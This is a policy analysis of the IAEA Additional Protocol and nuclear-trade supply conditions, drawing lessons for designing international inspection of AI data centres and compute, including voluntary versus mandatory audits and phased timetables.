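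The remaining tenth is still a lot of hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work as all the chips counted. A tenth of that is 1.7 million, or seventeen data centres of 100,000 H100s each. If the United States and China accepted inspection, coverage elsewhere would become much more important, because a company could avoid inspectors by renting or building in a country outside the treaty.

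New data centres are also going up fast enough that a treaty's coverage could rise or fall by several percentage points within a few years without any state joining or leaving. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. But it calls the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing American construction while China and the Gulf states try to catch up.

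An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American by ownership but Malaysian by location. The Additional Protocol applies mainly by territory. An AI treaty on that model would let inspectors into the data centre if Malaysia had joined, whether or not the United States had. Inspections in the 191 states could therefore cover some American-owned chips, although most of those chips are in the United States.

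Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, would not be among the 193. For years, the IAEA has applied safeguards there, including the measures of the Additional Protocol, through what it describes as non-governmental relations, and it leaves Taiwan out of its count of states. An AI inspectorate would need a similar arrangement to track chips from the factory.

For AI inspections, counting data centers may be more useful than counting countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A staff much smaller than the IAEA's could visit 86 sites regularly, if the governments concerned let them in.

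### Why states accepted the protocol

Countries as different as Japan and Palau have joined the Additional Protocol, and no single motive explains all 146 accessions. John Carlson, formerly Australia's chief safeguards official, told Hibbs that states join because they want assurance that their neighbours are not secretly working towards nuclear weapons and want to give the same assurance about themselves.

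States reasonably want assurance about their neighbours, as Carlson points out, but this may better explain why so many governments support the protocol as a general rule than why a particular government ratified it. A state that adopts the protocol opens its own sites, which reassures its neighbours. It gains assurance itself only if they adopt the protocol too, so we would expect worried states to bargain for joint accession. Argentina comes close to this pattern. Its officials privately told foreign counterparts that Brazil's resistance troubled them, but Hibbs thought Argentina might not join unless Brazil did. The fourteen EU members also moved together, though they already shared a nuclear inspectorate and a common legal framework. Most other states joined one at a time, with no visible bargain.

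The wish to signal peaceful intent explains a smaller number of cases fairly well. Libya signed in March 2004, three months after it renounced a secret weapons programme. Iraq signed in 2008 and brought its protocol into force in 2012. Both governments had reason to show that they had changed. Accepting the protocol is a credible signal only if it would cause trouble for a state with something to hide, as it did for South Korea, which soon had to explain its old experiments.

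Iran's record is less encouraging. It signed in December 2003, after the IAEA had found that it had failed to declare nuclear activities for eighteen years. It applied the protocol without a binding commitment, stopped about three years later, and then applied it provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021. Accepting the protocol is a weak signal if a government can stop applying it whenever relations turn bad. Signals from the Holy See and Palau could not have changed many minds either, because nobody suspected them of wanting nuclear weapons.

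Another explanation is American pressure. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* treats American leadership as central to the wider effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States did press other governments to accept the protocol, partly through conditions on nuclear trade. But other states were not simply following its example, because at least 83 had a protocol in force before the American one took effect. Pressure also doesn't explain why Cuba, which had little reason to please Washington, brought its protocol into force in June 2004. The countries that the United States most wanted to persuade, such as Brazil and Egypt, tied their refusal to disarmament by others and did not change their position. Hibbs warned that "bilateral bullying will be counterproductive" with them.

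Pressure probably had more effect in private than in public. At NPT conferences, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argued that they should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Yet 75 members of the movement had concluded protocols by 2012. Mexico, which objected to extra safeguards burdens in multilateral meetings, had a protocol in force from March 2011. Because each protocol is a separate agreement with the IAEA, a government could join quietly without giving up its public position. This makes outside influence hard to measure, since a government that gave way to pressure has good reason to describe the decision as its own.

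### Lighter inspection as a reward

Countries with large nuclear industries had a more practical incentive in the lighter routine inspection that follows a broader conclusion, an arrangement known as "integrated safeguards". The IAEA's current method for planning this work begins with the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. A state could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant or build a secret one. For each route, IAEA staff estimate how long it would take:

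- two years or less (near term)
- two to five years (medium term)
- five years or more (long term)

The staff focus most on short routes that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. They set a target for detecting each step and choose the inspections needed to meet it. One visit can serve several targets, and random timing reduces the number of visits needed. For steps that would take place in secret, the staff rely on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters.

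By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits a year stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and rose slightly for a few. These changes are relative to the states' inspection plans before the IAEA revised its method, so they do not measure the whole benefit of joining. They suggest that a state already in the system should not expect much further reduction in visits.

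The reward also has limits for a country like Japan, which has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004. Japan still runs a laboratory jointly with the IAEA at its Rokkasho reprocessing plant, because separated plutonium remains sensitive even in a state with a good record. A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own, as Ukraine did when Russia's invasion kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The prospect of fewer inspections gives no incentive to a country without nuclear plants to inspect. It can help explain why Japan or the EU's industrial states joined, but not why most of the 146 did. It also did not persuade Brazil or Argentina, though the IAEA regularly inspects facilities in both countries.

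### Practical help

For many of the smaller states, the obstacle was that nobody in the government had dealt with the protocol. When the IAEA approached countries from 2010 onwards, it found that some did not oppose the protocol but knew little about it. A country with one or two officials responsible for radiation safety may struggle to prepare an expanded declaration, even if it has almost nothing to declare. Japan, Britain and the United States set up programmes to help states write these declarations and involve their nuclear regulators. Japan also organises a group of states called the Friends of the Additional Protocol and trains officials through the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network.

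Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. Guinea, which had signed in 2011, brought its protocol into force in 2026. This is only one case, and Guinea might have done so without help. Still, help of this kind fits the recent accessions better than any strategic motive does. None of the states that have joined for the first time since 2020, such as Eritrea, Zimbabwe, Bolivia and Timor-Leste, has a nuclear power plant. The most likely explanation is that joining demanded little of these countries and someone asked them to join and helped them do it.

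The IAEA's plan of action, which dates from 2000, calls for intensified efforts "especially with those States having substantial nuclear activities", but most of the outreach has gone to countries with very few. Hibbs defended this in 2012, arguing that the large holdouts were not going to agree and would be easier to press once almost everyone else had joined. Fourteen years later, most of the states that were easy to persuade have joined, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not.

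### Which motives exist for AI?

The desire for assurance about a rival may well be a stronger motive for accepting inspections of AI than it was for most states that joined the protocol. American and Chinese officials each have reason to fear that the other side is secretly training a more capable model. Their countries hold about 90 per cent of the compute, so they could exchange access directly, as worried neighbours might have done in the nuclear case. Neither would gain much assurance if a state with no large data centres joined an agreement. But they would have this motive to accept inspections only if both sides opened their sites at about the same time, and it would weaken if either valued its lead more than knowing what the other was doing.

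Signalling is harder to carry over to AI. Before the protocol existed, states without nuclear weapons had already promised in the NPT not to build any, so a state that let inspectors search for secret plants was offering evidence that it had kept that promise. No state has promised to limit its training runs. A government that admitted inspectors to its data centres today could show how many chips it had, and perhaps what they were being used for, but there would be no agreed rule for judging the result. States would first have to agree on a limit, or at least on a declaration that inspectors could check.

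AI compute is not routinely inspected today, so no one can yet offer lighter inspection as a reward. An agreement could create that incentive by starting with heavy measures, such as resident auditors at every large site, and reducing them for states with a good record. The incentive would appeal most to countries with many data centres, which helps because those are the countries that matter. But the nuclear experience suggests some caution about how much this would achieve. States would have to accept the heavy measures first, and the IAEA has still not reached its broader conclusion for almost half the states that have both agreements.

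The United States would also lead differently on AI. It could urge other states to accept nuclear inspections while it waited more than ten years to bring its own, more limited protocol into force. With three-quarters of the AI compute on its territory, it would be the main place to inspect.

Practical help has the most direct counterpart in AI, and it could begin before any treaty. Governments and research groups could train officials to keep an inventory of chips, read a data centre's power records or compare import figures with what operators report. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already points to an open database of AI chip imports that uses customs records. This help would be most useful in countries that expect to host large data centres for foreign companies, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia. These countries may have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips on their territory before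 they have any officials assigned to track them.

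## Should inspection start as a voluntary step or as an obligation?

States may choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol, and 146 have done so. The comprehensive safeguards agreement, however, is compulsory for NPT members without nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Equatorial Guinea was the only such member still without one, according to an automatic transcript of a session of the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026).

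By those figures, an obligation works better, but the compulsory agreement also spread slowly. The NPT gives a new member eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring its agreement into force, yet six members concluded theirs only after the 2022 conference, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect.

### Why the protocol became voluntary

The choice arose from a legal argument within Programme 93+2, the IAEA's reform effort of the 1990s. Some experts thought the IAEA needed no new authority because comprehensive safeguards agreements already provided for special inspections, which it could begin to use. Others answered that case-by-case requests were a poor basis for routine work and wanted standard reports and procedures for every state. The second view prevailed, according to *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), an article by the former Australian safeguards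 official John Carlson for VERTIC, a British research centre on verification.

That decision produced a new legal document, which binds only the states that consent to it. During the negotiations of 1996 and 1997, some participants said they regarded adoption as voluntary. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, agreed, and so did his successor, Mohamed ElBaradei.

The IAEA's Board probably could not have imposed the protocol. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and a state, so the Board cannot rewrite it alone. Amending the NPT would have required approval from a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the Board. Even then, the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. The realistic alternative to a voluntary protocol in 1997 was probably more aggressive use of special inspections, which North Korea had already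 defied.

### Is the protocol really optional?

Carlson concedes that joining any treaty is formally a sovereign decision. But he argues, much as the IAEA does, that the protocol only sets out how inspectors will check NPT members' existing promise to declare all their nuclear material.

Carlson also argues from the wording of the NPT. Article III requires states to accept inspection in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system". The standard comprehensive agreement did not exist when the treaty took effect in 1970, so the phrase could not have referred only to that agreement. Carlson takes it to mean a system that develops over time and now includes the protocol, so in his view states can't choose which parts to accept.

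Carlson also relies on what states do. In March 2011, 62 NPT members without nuclear weapons had significant nuclear activities. Of these, 55 had signed a protocol and 47 had brought one into force. He concludes that international practice has made the two agreements together the NPT's inspection standard.

The opposing case depends on what the older comprehensive safeguards agreement allows. Laura Rockwood, a former head lawyer for safeguards at the IAEA, reads its second paragraph as authority to look for undeclared material. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) rejects that reading and welcomes the fact that many states remain unpersuaded. Russia's delegate argued similarly at the 2026 conference, saying that comprehensive agreements did not originally provide for checks on undeclared activities and that states did not give the IAEA a policing role when they created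 the NPT. If that is right, the protocol imposes a new duty, and a state that refuses it is breaking no earlier promise.

The Non-Aligned Movement takes the broader position that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). Some states that have joined the protocol also defend the right to refuse it. South Africa, which concluded its protocol in 2002, wants every state to have one but thinks joining should be voluntary.

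Carlson's argument from practice is his weakest. Most states joined the Protocol on the understanding that they had a choice, so their decisions are poor evidence that others have none. Brazil, Egypt and others have also objected throughout, which makes it difficult to claim that the NPT's members have agreed on a new meaning for the treaty. His argument from the NPT is stronger, but it supports only the conclusion that states must give the IAEA a complete declaration and let it check for completeness, without necessarily having to accept the Protocol's particular tools.

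A state can still accept the duty in principle but refuse the best means of checking it. Carlson suggests that the IAEA could seek equivalent information and access from such states through special inspections. He admits this would be clumsy, but it would stop states from escaping scrutiny by declining to sign the Additional Protocol.

### What the treaty conferences decided

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The protocol has come up repeatedly:

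| Conference | Proposal or text on the protocol | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The Netherlands and Sweden proposed making it a requirement | Other states called this premature |
| 2010 | A "sovereign decision", but a legal obligation once in force; both agreements together form the "enhanced verification standard" | Adopted |
| 2022 | A sovereign decision, but a legal obligation once in force; states without one encouraged to join | No agreed document |
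| 2026, first draft | A sovereign decision; both agreements together form the enhanced standard for a state that has them | Revised |
| 2026, last draft | A "voluntary, sovereign decision", with no reference to a standard | No agreed document |

The 2010 text was a compromise. Hibbs reports that Non-Aligned states had blocked a statement that the protocol was the NPT's inspection standard, although Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates broke with the movement over its refusal to accept more inspection. The conference instead borrowed the milder phrase "enhanced verification standard" from a resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states. The IAEA applies that phrase only to states that already have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, so it does not oblige other states to do anything. Action 30 of the 2010 document,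 which Egypt still cites, calls for both agreements to apply universally once states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also ended without a final document, but for other reasons. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it occupies.

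The protocol was in dispute in 2026. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the protocol, reproduces the successive drafts. The conference president's first draft described the decision to join as "sovereign". The second revision described it as "voluntary" and "sovereign", and delegates spent part of the afternoon of 18 May arguing over the addition of "voluntary".

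Japan wanted the word "voluntary" removed because the IAEA's own resolutions do not contain it. France and Australia considered it redundant beside "sovereign". Brazil, supported by Argentina, wanted a single paragraph on the Additional Protocol that opened with its voluntary nature. Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, and Russia also wanted the word kept. Cameroon objected to the phrase "enhanced verification standard" because it might suggest that the protocol was an implicit obligation or a condition of nuclear trade.

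The next draft gave the sceptics most of what they had asked for. Its single paragraph opened with the voluntary nature of the decision to join and no longer referred to a standard. It also made a smaller concession to Japan. The earlier draft had encouraged states to apply the protocol provisionally "in conformity with their national legislation", and the new one dropped that phrase because Japan feared it might let national law limit inspectors' access. The new draft still urged all remaining states to join as soon as possible.

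On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus, so the draft was not adopted and the 2010 document is still the last agreed one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence on Iran. But the final 2026 draft suggests what compromise is now possible, and it is less favourable to the protocol than the 2010 text.

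### Did the voluntary start create a lasting right to refuse?

The wording became softer between 2000 and 2026, even as more states joined. In 2000 the protocol was new, and "premature" was a reasonable answer to a proposal to make it compulsory. By 2026, 140 states had both agreements. But under a consensus rule, the number of supporters matters less than whether anyone objects, and the states most likely to object are those that have not joined.

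Making the protocol voluntary at first attracted signatories, and it probably helped Non-Aligned states sign while their movement opposed any new obligation. By 2011, 55 of the 62 states that Carlson counted as having significant nuclear activities had signed. If the IAEA had insisted that members were already bound to accept the protocol, some of those 55 might have spent those years disputing that claim.

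States already had the right to refuse before 1997, and the voluntary start that brought in these members put that right in writing. Brazil and Egypt can now cite a text that the whole membership adopted in 2010, so supporters of the protocol have to argue against wording they accepted themselves.

A second drawback is that nobody set a date for reconsidering whether the protocol should stay voluntary. Its model text has a procedure for updating the technical lists but none for making the protocol compulsory. That change could only be made at a conference where any holdout could block it.

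### Goodwill and legal duty

The IAEA has also sought access without a legal right to it. Hibbs describes several cases in which it relied on "transparency visits", which a state permits as a courtesy. South Korea is the clearest example, because the IAEA dealt with the same government and laboratories before and after the protocol applied.

South Korea denied its past nuclear work for years and refused to show its laser equipment. The work came to light within about six months of its protocol taking effect in February 2004. Its first declaration under the protocol was due that August, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Officials had been able to turn down a request, but now they had to disclose the work or sign a false declaration.

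Voluntary visits can reveal little, as Iran showed in the 1990s. It let inspectors see a few sites that foreign intelligence or public sources had linked to undeclared work. Iran arranged the visits in advance, and the inspectors found no violations. This was worse than no visits, because it gave some reassurance about a country that was hiding nuclear work at the time.

Iran first applied the protocol in 2003, without ratifying it. Hibbs considers inspectors' visits in this period less effective than complementary access under a binding protocol, because they depended on Iran's cooperation. VERTIC dates the end of the arrangement to 2005, about a year earlier than Hibbs's account implies.

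The second attempt was more carefully designed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification by parliament in October 2023, eight years after the deal was adopted. In return, Iran received sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless the sanctions eased, and Iran stopped in February 2021. By October 2023 the deal was no longer working and could not be used to enforce the commitment to seek ratification.

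Inspection in Iran has become much harder since then. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive safeguards agreement, by 19 votes out of 35. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan the same month, and further strikes followed in February, March and April 2026. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that the attacks ended the IAEA's "continuity of knowledge" in Iran, its unbroken record of where the nuclear material is.

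At the 2026 conference, the United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that an earlier passage condemning the attacks had disappeared. Iran has still not ratified the protocol it signed in 2003, and its government can now argue that foreign aircraft bombed the very sites it had opened to inspectors. Other governments may also conclude that disclosing where their facilities are is risky.

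These cases do not prove that legal duty alone explains the different outcomes. South Korea was an American ally with a large nuclear industry that depended on foreign trade, and by 2004 it had decided to accept close inspection, while Iran had not. Governments that ratify are likely to be more cooperative to begin with, which makes ratification look more effective than it is.

North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 even though it had a legal duty to accept one, and the IAEA reported it to the Board for non-compliance. Inspectors still did not get into the building, but the refusal became a breach that other states could act on, whereas South Korea's refusal to show its laser equipment had no such effect. An obligation can probably do no more than this against a determined government, though it can do more with a hesitant one, as South Korea seems to have been.

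### What is voluntary in AI, and what is law?

AI companies already disclose a fair amount by choice. Most leading developers publish system cards for their major models, and Krawec's proposal for voluntary reporting would build on these. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to new models before and after release.

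The most specific promise came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks would lead a company to hold back a model and how the company would test for them. Several companies missed the date and faced no penalty.

Governments have promised one another less. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. In it, they acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm, but the declaration does not give anyone inspection rights.

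The EU's AI Act now imposes some binding duties on companies. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, and must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which gives it a right to inspect models but not data centres.

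California turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty in about two years. A few companies wrote their own safety frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026. By contrast, adopting the Additional Protocol is still voluntary for states after 29 years.

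The main difference is who has to agree. California's legislature needed only a majority to bind companies that had never volunteered. No legislature has similar power over sovereign states. The Californian example is therefore good evidence that voluntary practice can help bring about national law, but weak evidence that it would lead to international inspection.

National law can also disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. He also ordered owners of very large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were, which was close to a nuclear-style declaration of sites. These duties rested on a presidential order alone, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later, in January 2025, before any regular reporting system had become established.

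### How the EU code handles refusal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, handles refusal better than the nuclear system does. The code is voluntary and describes how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act on safety, transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

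Meta's refusal to sign the code did not release it from the Act. A company that stays outside the code has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that such companies will face more requests for information. States that refuse the Additional Protocol have a much lighter burden. They must still declare everything, but nobody requires them to offer another way of checking that they have done so.

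An AI agreement could copy the European arrangement. Every member would have to declare all its large data centres and give inspectors adequate evidence that the list was complete. A standard protocol would set out one accepted way to do this, using site visits, power records and chip counts. A state that disliked part of the protocol could propose a substitute, but it would have to show that the substitute worked. This would remove the ambiguity that Carlson and his critics have argued over for years.

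### Building up to international audits

Several proposals for AI would start with national regulation and add international checks later. One is Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four possible institutions for governing frontier AI. Under his plan, governments would require risk assessments and advance approval for the largest models, and data centres would report how their customers use them. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. A further agreement on advanced chips would give states a reason to take part.

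This order is attractive because the international agency would not have to build everything itself. If a national regulator already collected usage reports from data centres, foreign auditors could begin by checking a sample of those reports. They could visit one site, compare its report with electricity bills and chip serial numbers, and find out which records were missing. The host could keep the auditors away from customers' data during the first visits.

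Trial audits would be worth having even without a treaty, because inspectors know very little about how their methods work at full scale. They would show how long it takes to count the chips in a large hall, or how often an honest operator's records fail to match. But a trial at a site that the host has chosen is not evidence about other sites. The inspection visits to Iran in the 1990s show the danger of treating a successful trial as proof that the host is complying. Governments would do better to describe these audits as tests of the method and to publish no verdict on the host.

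A sequence like this is most likely to fail between one step and the next. A country might regulate its own companies and then see no reason to admit foreign inspectors. The spread of the Additional Protocol stalled in a similar way, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not adopted it.

### Three ways to begin

A purely voluntary scheme could start soonest, because any government could invite auditors to a data centre next year, and a few allies probably would. It would suit countries that want to attract investment or prove they are reliable hosts. But like the Additional Protocol, it might attract many states with little to inspect, and it would be of little use without both the United States and China. It would also leave each member free to suspend inspections just when others became suspicious.

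Making inspection mandatory from the start would avoid this. The basic NPT agreement is the best precedent, since almost every state required to have one now does. But it binds only states that join the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Negotiators might also have to weaken the inspections to get an agreement at all. The original safeguards system had this weakness, which became clear only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

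Officials from some countries opposed to a compulsory Additional Protocol also objected that resentful governments would accept it on paper and then fail to carry it out, and that this would damage the protocol's credibility everywhere. Hibbs rejects the argument because the IAEA could report such a government to its Board, as it can under the older agreement. That seems right for an isolated case, but an AI inspectorate would be in a weaker position if the resentful government were the United States or China, because no other member could put much pressure on that government.

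The third design is a voluntary trial with a fixed date on which inspection becomes binding. Engineers could test their methods before states had to depend on them. The design would also settle in advance whether inspection is mandatory, which NPT conferences have failed to settle for the Additional Protocol since 2000. The EU used a similar timetable for the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and scheduled duties for model developers to start after one year and fines after two.

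Iran's 2015 deal also set a date for ratification, but Iran had promised only to *seek* ratification after eight years, so a second decision was still necessary. Before then, the American government changed and abandoned the deal. A stronger version would have states ratify the binding text at the outset and delay only the date it takes effect. A government that changed its mind would then have to withdraw openly, instead of just leaving the text unratified as Iran could.

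Suppose the United States and China ratified such an agreement in 2027. Each might open two data centres to trial audits during 2028. From January 2029, both would have to declare all large sites and admit inspectors to count chips and read power meters, since those methods already exist. Checks on what the chips were computing would become binding once the parties had approved a tool that worked. The agreement would have to name an outside panel to judge whether a tool worked, or either side could delay forever by finding fault with every one.

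Even deadlines set in law can be postponed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were late. A deadline for mandatory AI inspection would face the same pressure, and either country might use the trial period to finish a training run that the rules would later forbid. A short trial would limit both problems. So would requiring records from the first day, so that inspectors could later check what happened before their powers began.

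The fixed date seems the best of the three for an agreement between the leading AI powers, if they can agree on anything binding. If they can't, trial audits among willing countries are still worth running, but those countries' first joint statement should not say that inspection is, and will remain, each state's voluntary and sovereign decision. That sentence would do no harm at first, but a holdout could still be quoting it decades later.

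## Did tying nuclear trade to the Additional Protocol work?

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but exporters can refuse to sell reactors, fuel and equipment to states that reject it. Some exporters have set a supply condition, a rule that a buyer gets a technology only if it accepts inspection. The condition has had modest results. It worked best with a buyer that was already willing to accept inspection, and the United States, which did most to promote it, dropped it for Saudi Arabia in 2026.

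### From all nuclear trade to a few technologies

Australia has the strictest condition. Hibbs found in 2012 that only Australia explicitly required an Additional Protocol for all trade in nuclear equipment or materials. But Australia exports uranium and builds no reactors, and customers who dislike its terms can buy uranium from Kazakhstan, the largest producer.

American companies can sell reactors and certain nuclear materials only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act sets nine conditions for these agreements. For instance, a buyer without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and it needs American consent to enrich what it receives. The Additional Protocol is not among the nine, but American governments have long asked for it as a matter of policy. The Arms Control Association,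 which opposes the Saudi agreement, names Argentina, Brazil and India as earlier exceptions to that policy in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

Congress tried to strengthen this policy in its defence law for 2020. A president who wants an agreement without the protocol must now send Congress a report justifying the omission. The Trump administration sent one about Saudi Arabia in November 2025 and signed the agreement eight months later. Many members of Congress want buyers to also give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently, a promise known as the "gold standard".

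The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 exporting states agree common guidelines for nuclear trade, sets the loosest condition, but also the one backed by the most countries. The Group grew out of India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium made in a research reactor supplied by Canada. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) describes a decade of American diplomacy that led the Group to tighten its guidelines in 2011. Members should now export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. A state without a protocol can still qualify if it applies other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board, such as the regional system that Brazil and Argentina share. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they do not require a protocol for exports of reactors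 or fuel.

### Why the Group stopped at enrichment and reprocessing

Before 2011 the Group had planned to consider requiring a protocol for all nuclear trade. Opponents raised the familiar objection that governments forced to accept the protocol would carry it out badly. The Group decides by consensus, so either Brazil or Argentina, both members, could have blocked the plan.

Hibbs replied that the IAEA could report such a government to its Board. That answers the legal point, but a reluctant government can also comply slowly without openly breaking any rule. Argentine officials told American counterparts that preparing an expanded declaration might be a bigger obstacle for them than politics. Other countries with a complex fuel cycle needed five years or more to put the protocol fully into effect. Inspectors would therefore find it hard to tell whether a government was slow because it was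 unwilling or because it was overworked.

Still, a slow declaration helps inspectors more than none, and there is little sign that buyers sign the full protocol under commercial pressure and then ignore it. Iran comes closest to what the objectors feared, but it applied the protocol in return for sanctions relief and openly stopped. Unwilling buyers have more often negotiated weaker terms or gone to another supplier.

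Many developing countries also object that the condition is unfair. They gave up nuclear weapons in the NPT and expected access to civilian nuclear technology in return, so they see a further condition as a demand to give up more for access they have already earned.

Limiting the rule to enrichment and reprocessing satisfied the objectors but gave suppliers little leverage. The Group already discouraged such exports, and the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. A country that only wants electricity can buy reactors and fuel without being subject to the rule. The slowdown in accessions after 2012 has other causes, but the rule clearly did not produce a surge in accessions.

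### The United Arab Emirates: a willing buyer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the strictest terms. It promised in its 2009 agreement with the United States to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and it brought an Additional Protocol into force in December 2010. Nuclear power now supplies 25 per cent of its electricity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*.

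How much American leverage contributed to this is harder to determine. The UAE had announced in 2008 that it would renounce enrichment and accept the protocol, and the Council describes the country's acceptance of strict safeguards as voluntary. With four reactors planned, the UAE had little economic reason to enrich its own uranium and an obvious interest in looking different from Iran, across the Gulf.

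In December 2009 the UAE chose a group led by South Korea's KEPCO to build its plant with Korean reactors. It still needed the American agreement, because the Korean design used American technology that Washington had to approve for export. A country that supplies one essential part can therefore set conditions for a plant that someone else builds.

In return, the United States also promised the UAE that no other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons would receive more favourable terms, and that the UAE could ask to revise its agreement if one did. The Saudi agreement may give the UAE grounds to request a revision.

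### India: the exemption came first

Suppliers had much stronger leverage over India. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, and from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred almost all nuclear exports to it. By 2008 a uranium shortage was keeping its reactors well below capacity.

The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and asked the Group to exempt it, which the Group did in September 2008. India had promised to adopt an Additional Protocol as part of the bargain, but its protocol took effect only in July 2014. By then India had bought uranium from Russia, France and Kazakhstan.

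India's protocol is also weak. As a state outside the NPT, India did not have to accept the whole model text. Its version mainly covers reports on exports and gives inspectors no complementary access. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because India is open about its weapons programme. But it shows the limits of requiring "an Additional Protocol" without specifying the contents. Despite its strictness, Australia signed an agreement to sell uranium to India six weeks after this protocol took effect.

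The United States also gained little commercially. The Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the two countries completed their agreement in 2008.

### Egypt: a supplier that did not ask

Egypt agreed in 2015 to buy four large reactors from Russia's state company Rosatom, and construction began at El Dabaa in 2022. Russia is lending most of the money. Egypt has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so inspectors will monitor the reactors and their fuel, but Egypt has no Additional Protocol and Russia did not require one.

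The sale did not break the Group's 2011 rule, which does not apply to reactors. Egypt also does not need to buy enrichment technology for El Dabaa, since Rosatom will supply the fuel. South Korea has accepted the protocol itself, but one of its state companies still won a contract in 2022 to build the plant's turbine halls.

Egypt would have been hard to persuade even if suppliers had been united. Some diplomats told Hibbs that Egypt opposed any further verification commitments in principle, and Egyptian officials have sometimes tied the protocol to Israel's nuclear disarmament. But nobody tested whether Egypt would have given up the reactors rather than accept the protocol.

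Egypt is now one of the few states with nuclear facilities that have not accepted the protocol. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, published by a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, counts 55 of the 65 states with nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons as having accepted it. Many of the 55, including Japan and the EU's industrial states, joined well before the 2011 rule, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of trade conditions.

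### Saudi Arabia: the condition dropped

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over a nuclear pact for more than a decade. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia refused American demands to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), the pact would last 30 years and provide for American-designed reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

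The agreement allows enrichment only after the two governments complete a two-year study and then agree in writing. A Saudi plant that used American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, a normal level for reactor fuel, or up to 20 per cent if the governments agreed after a second study.

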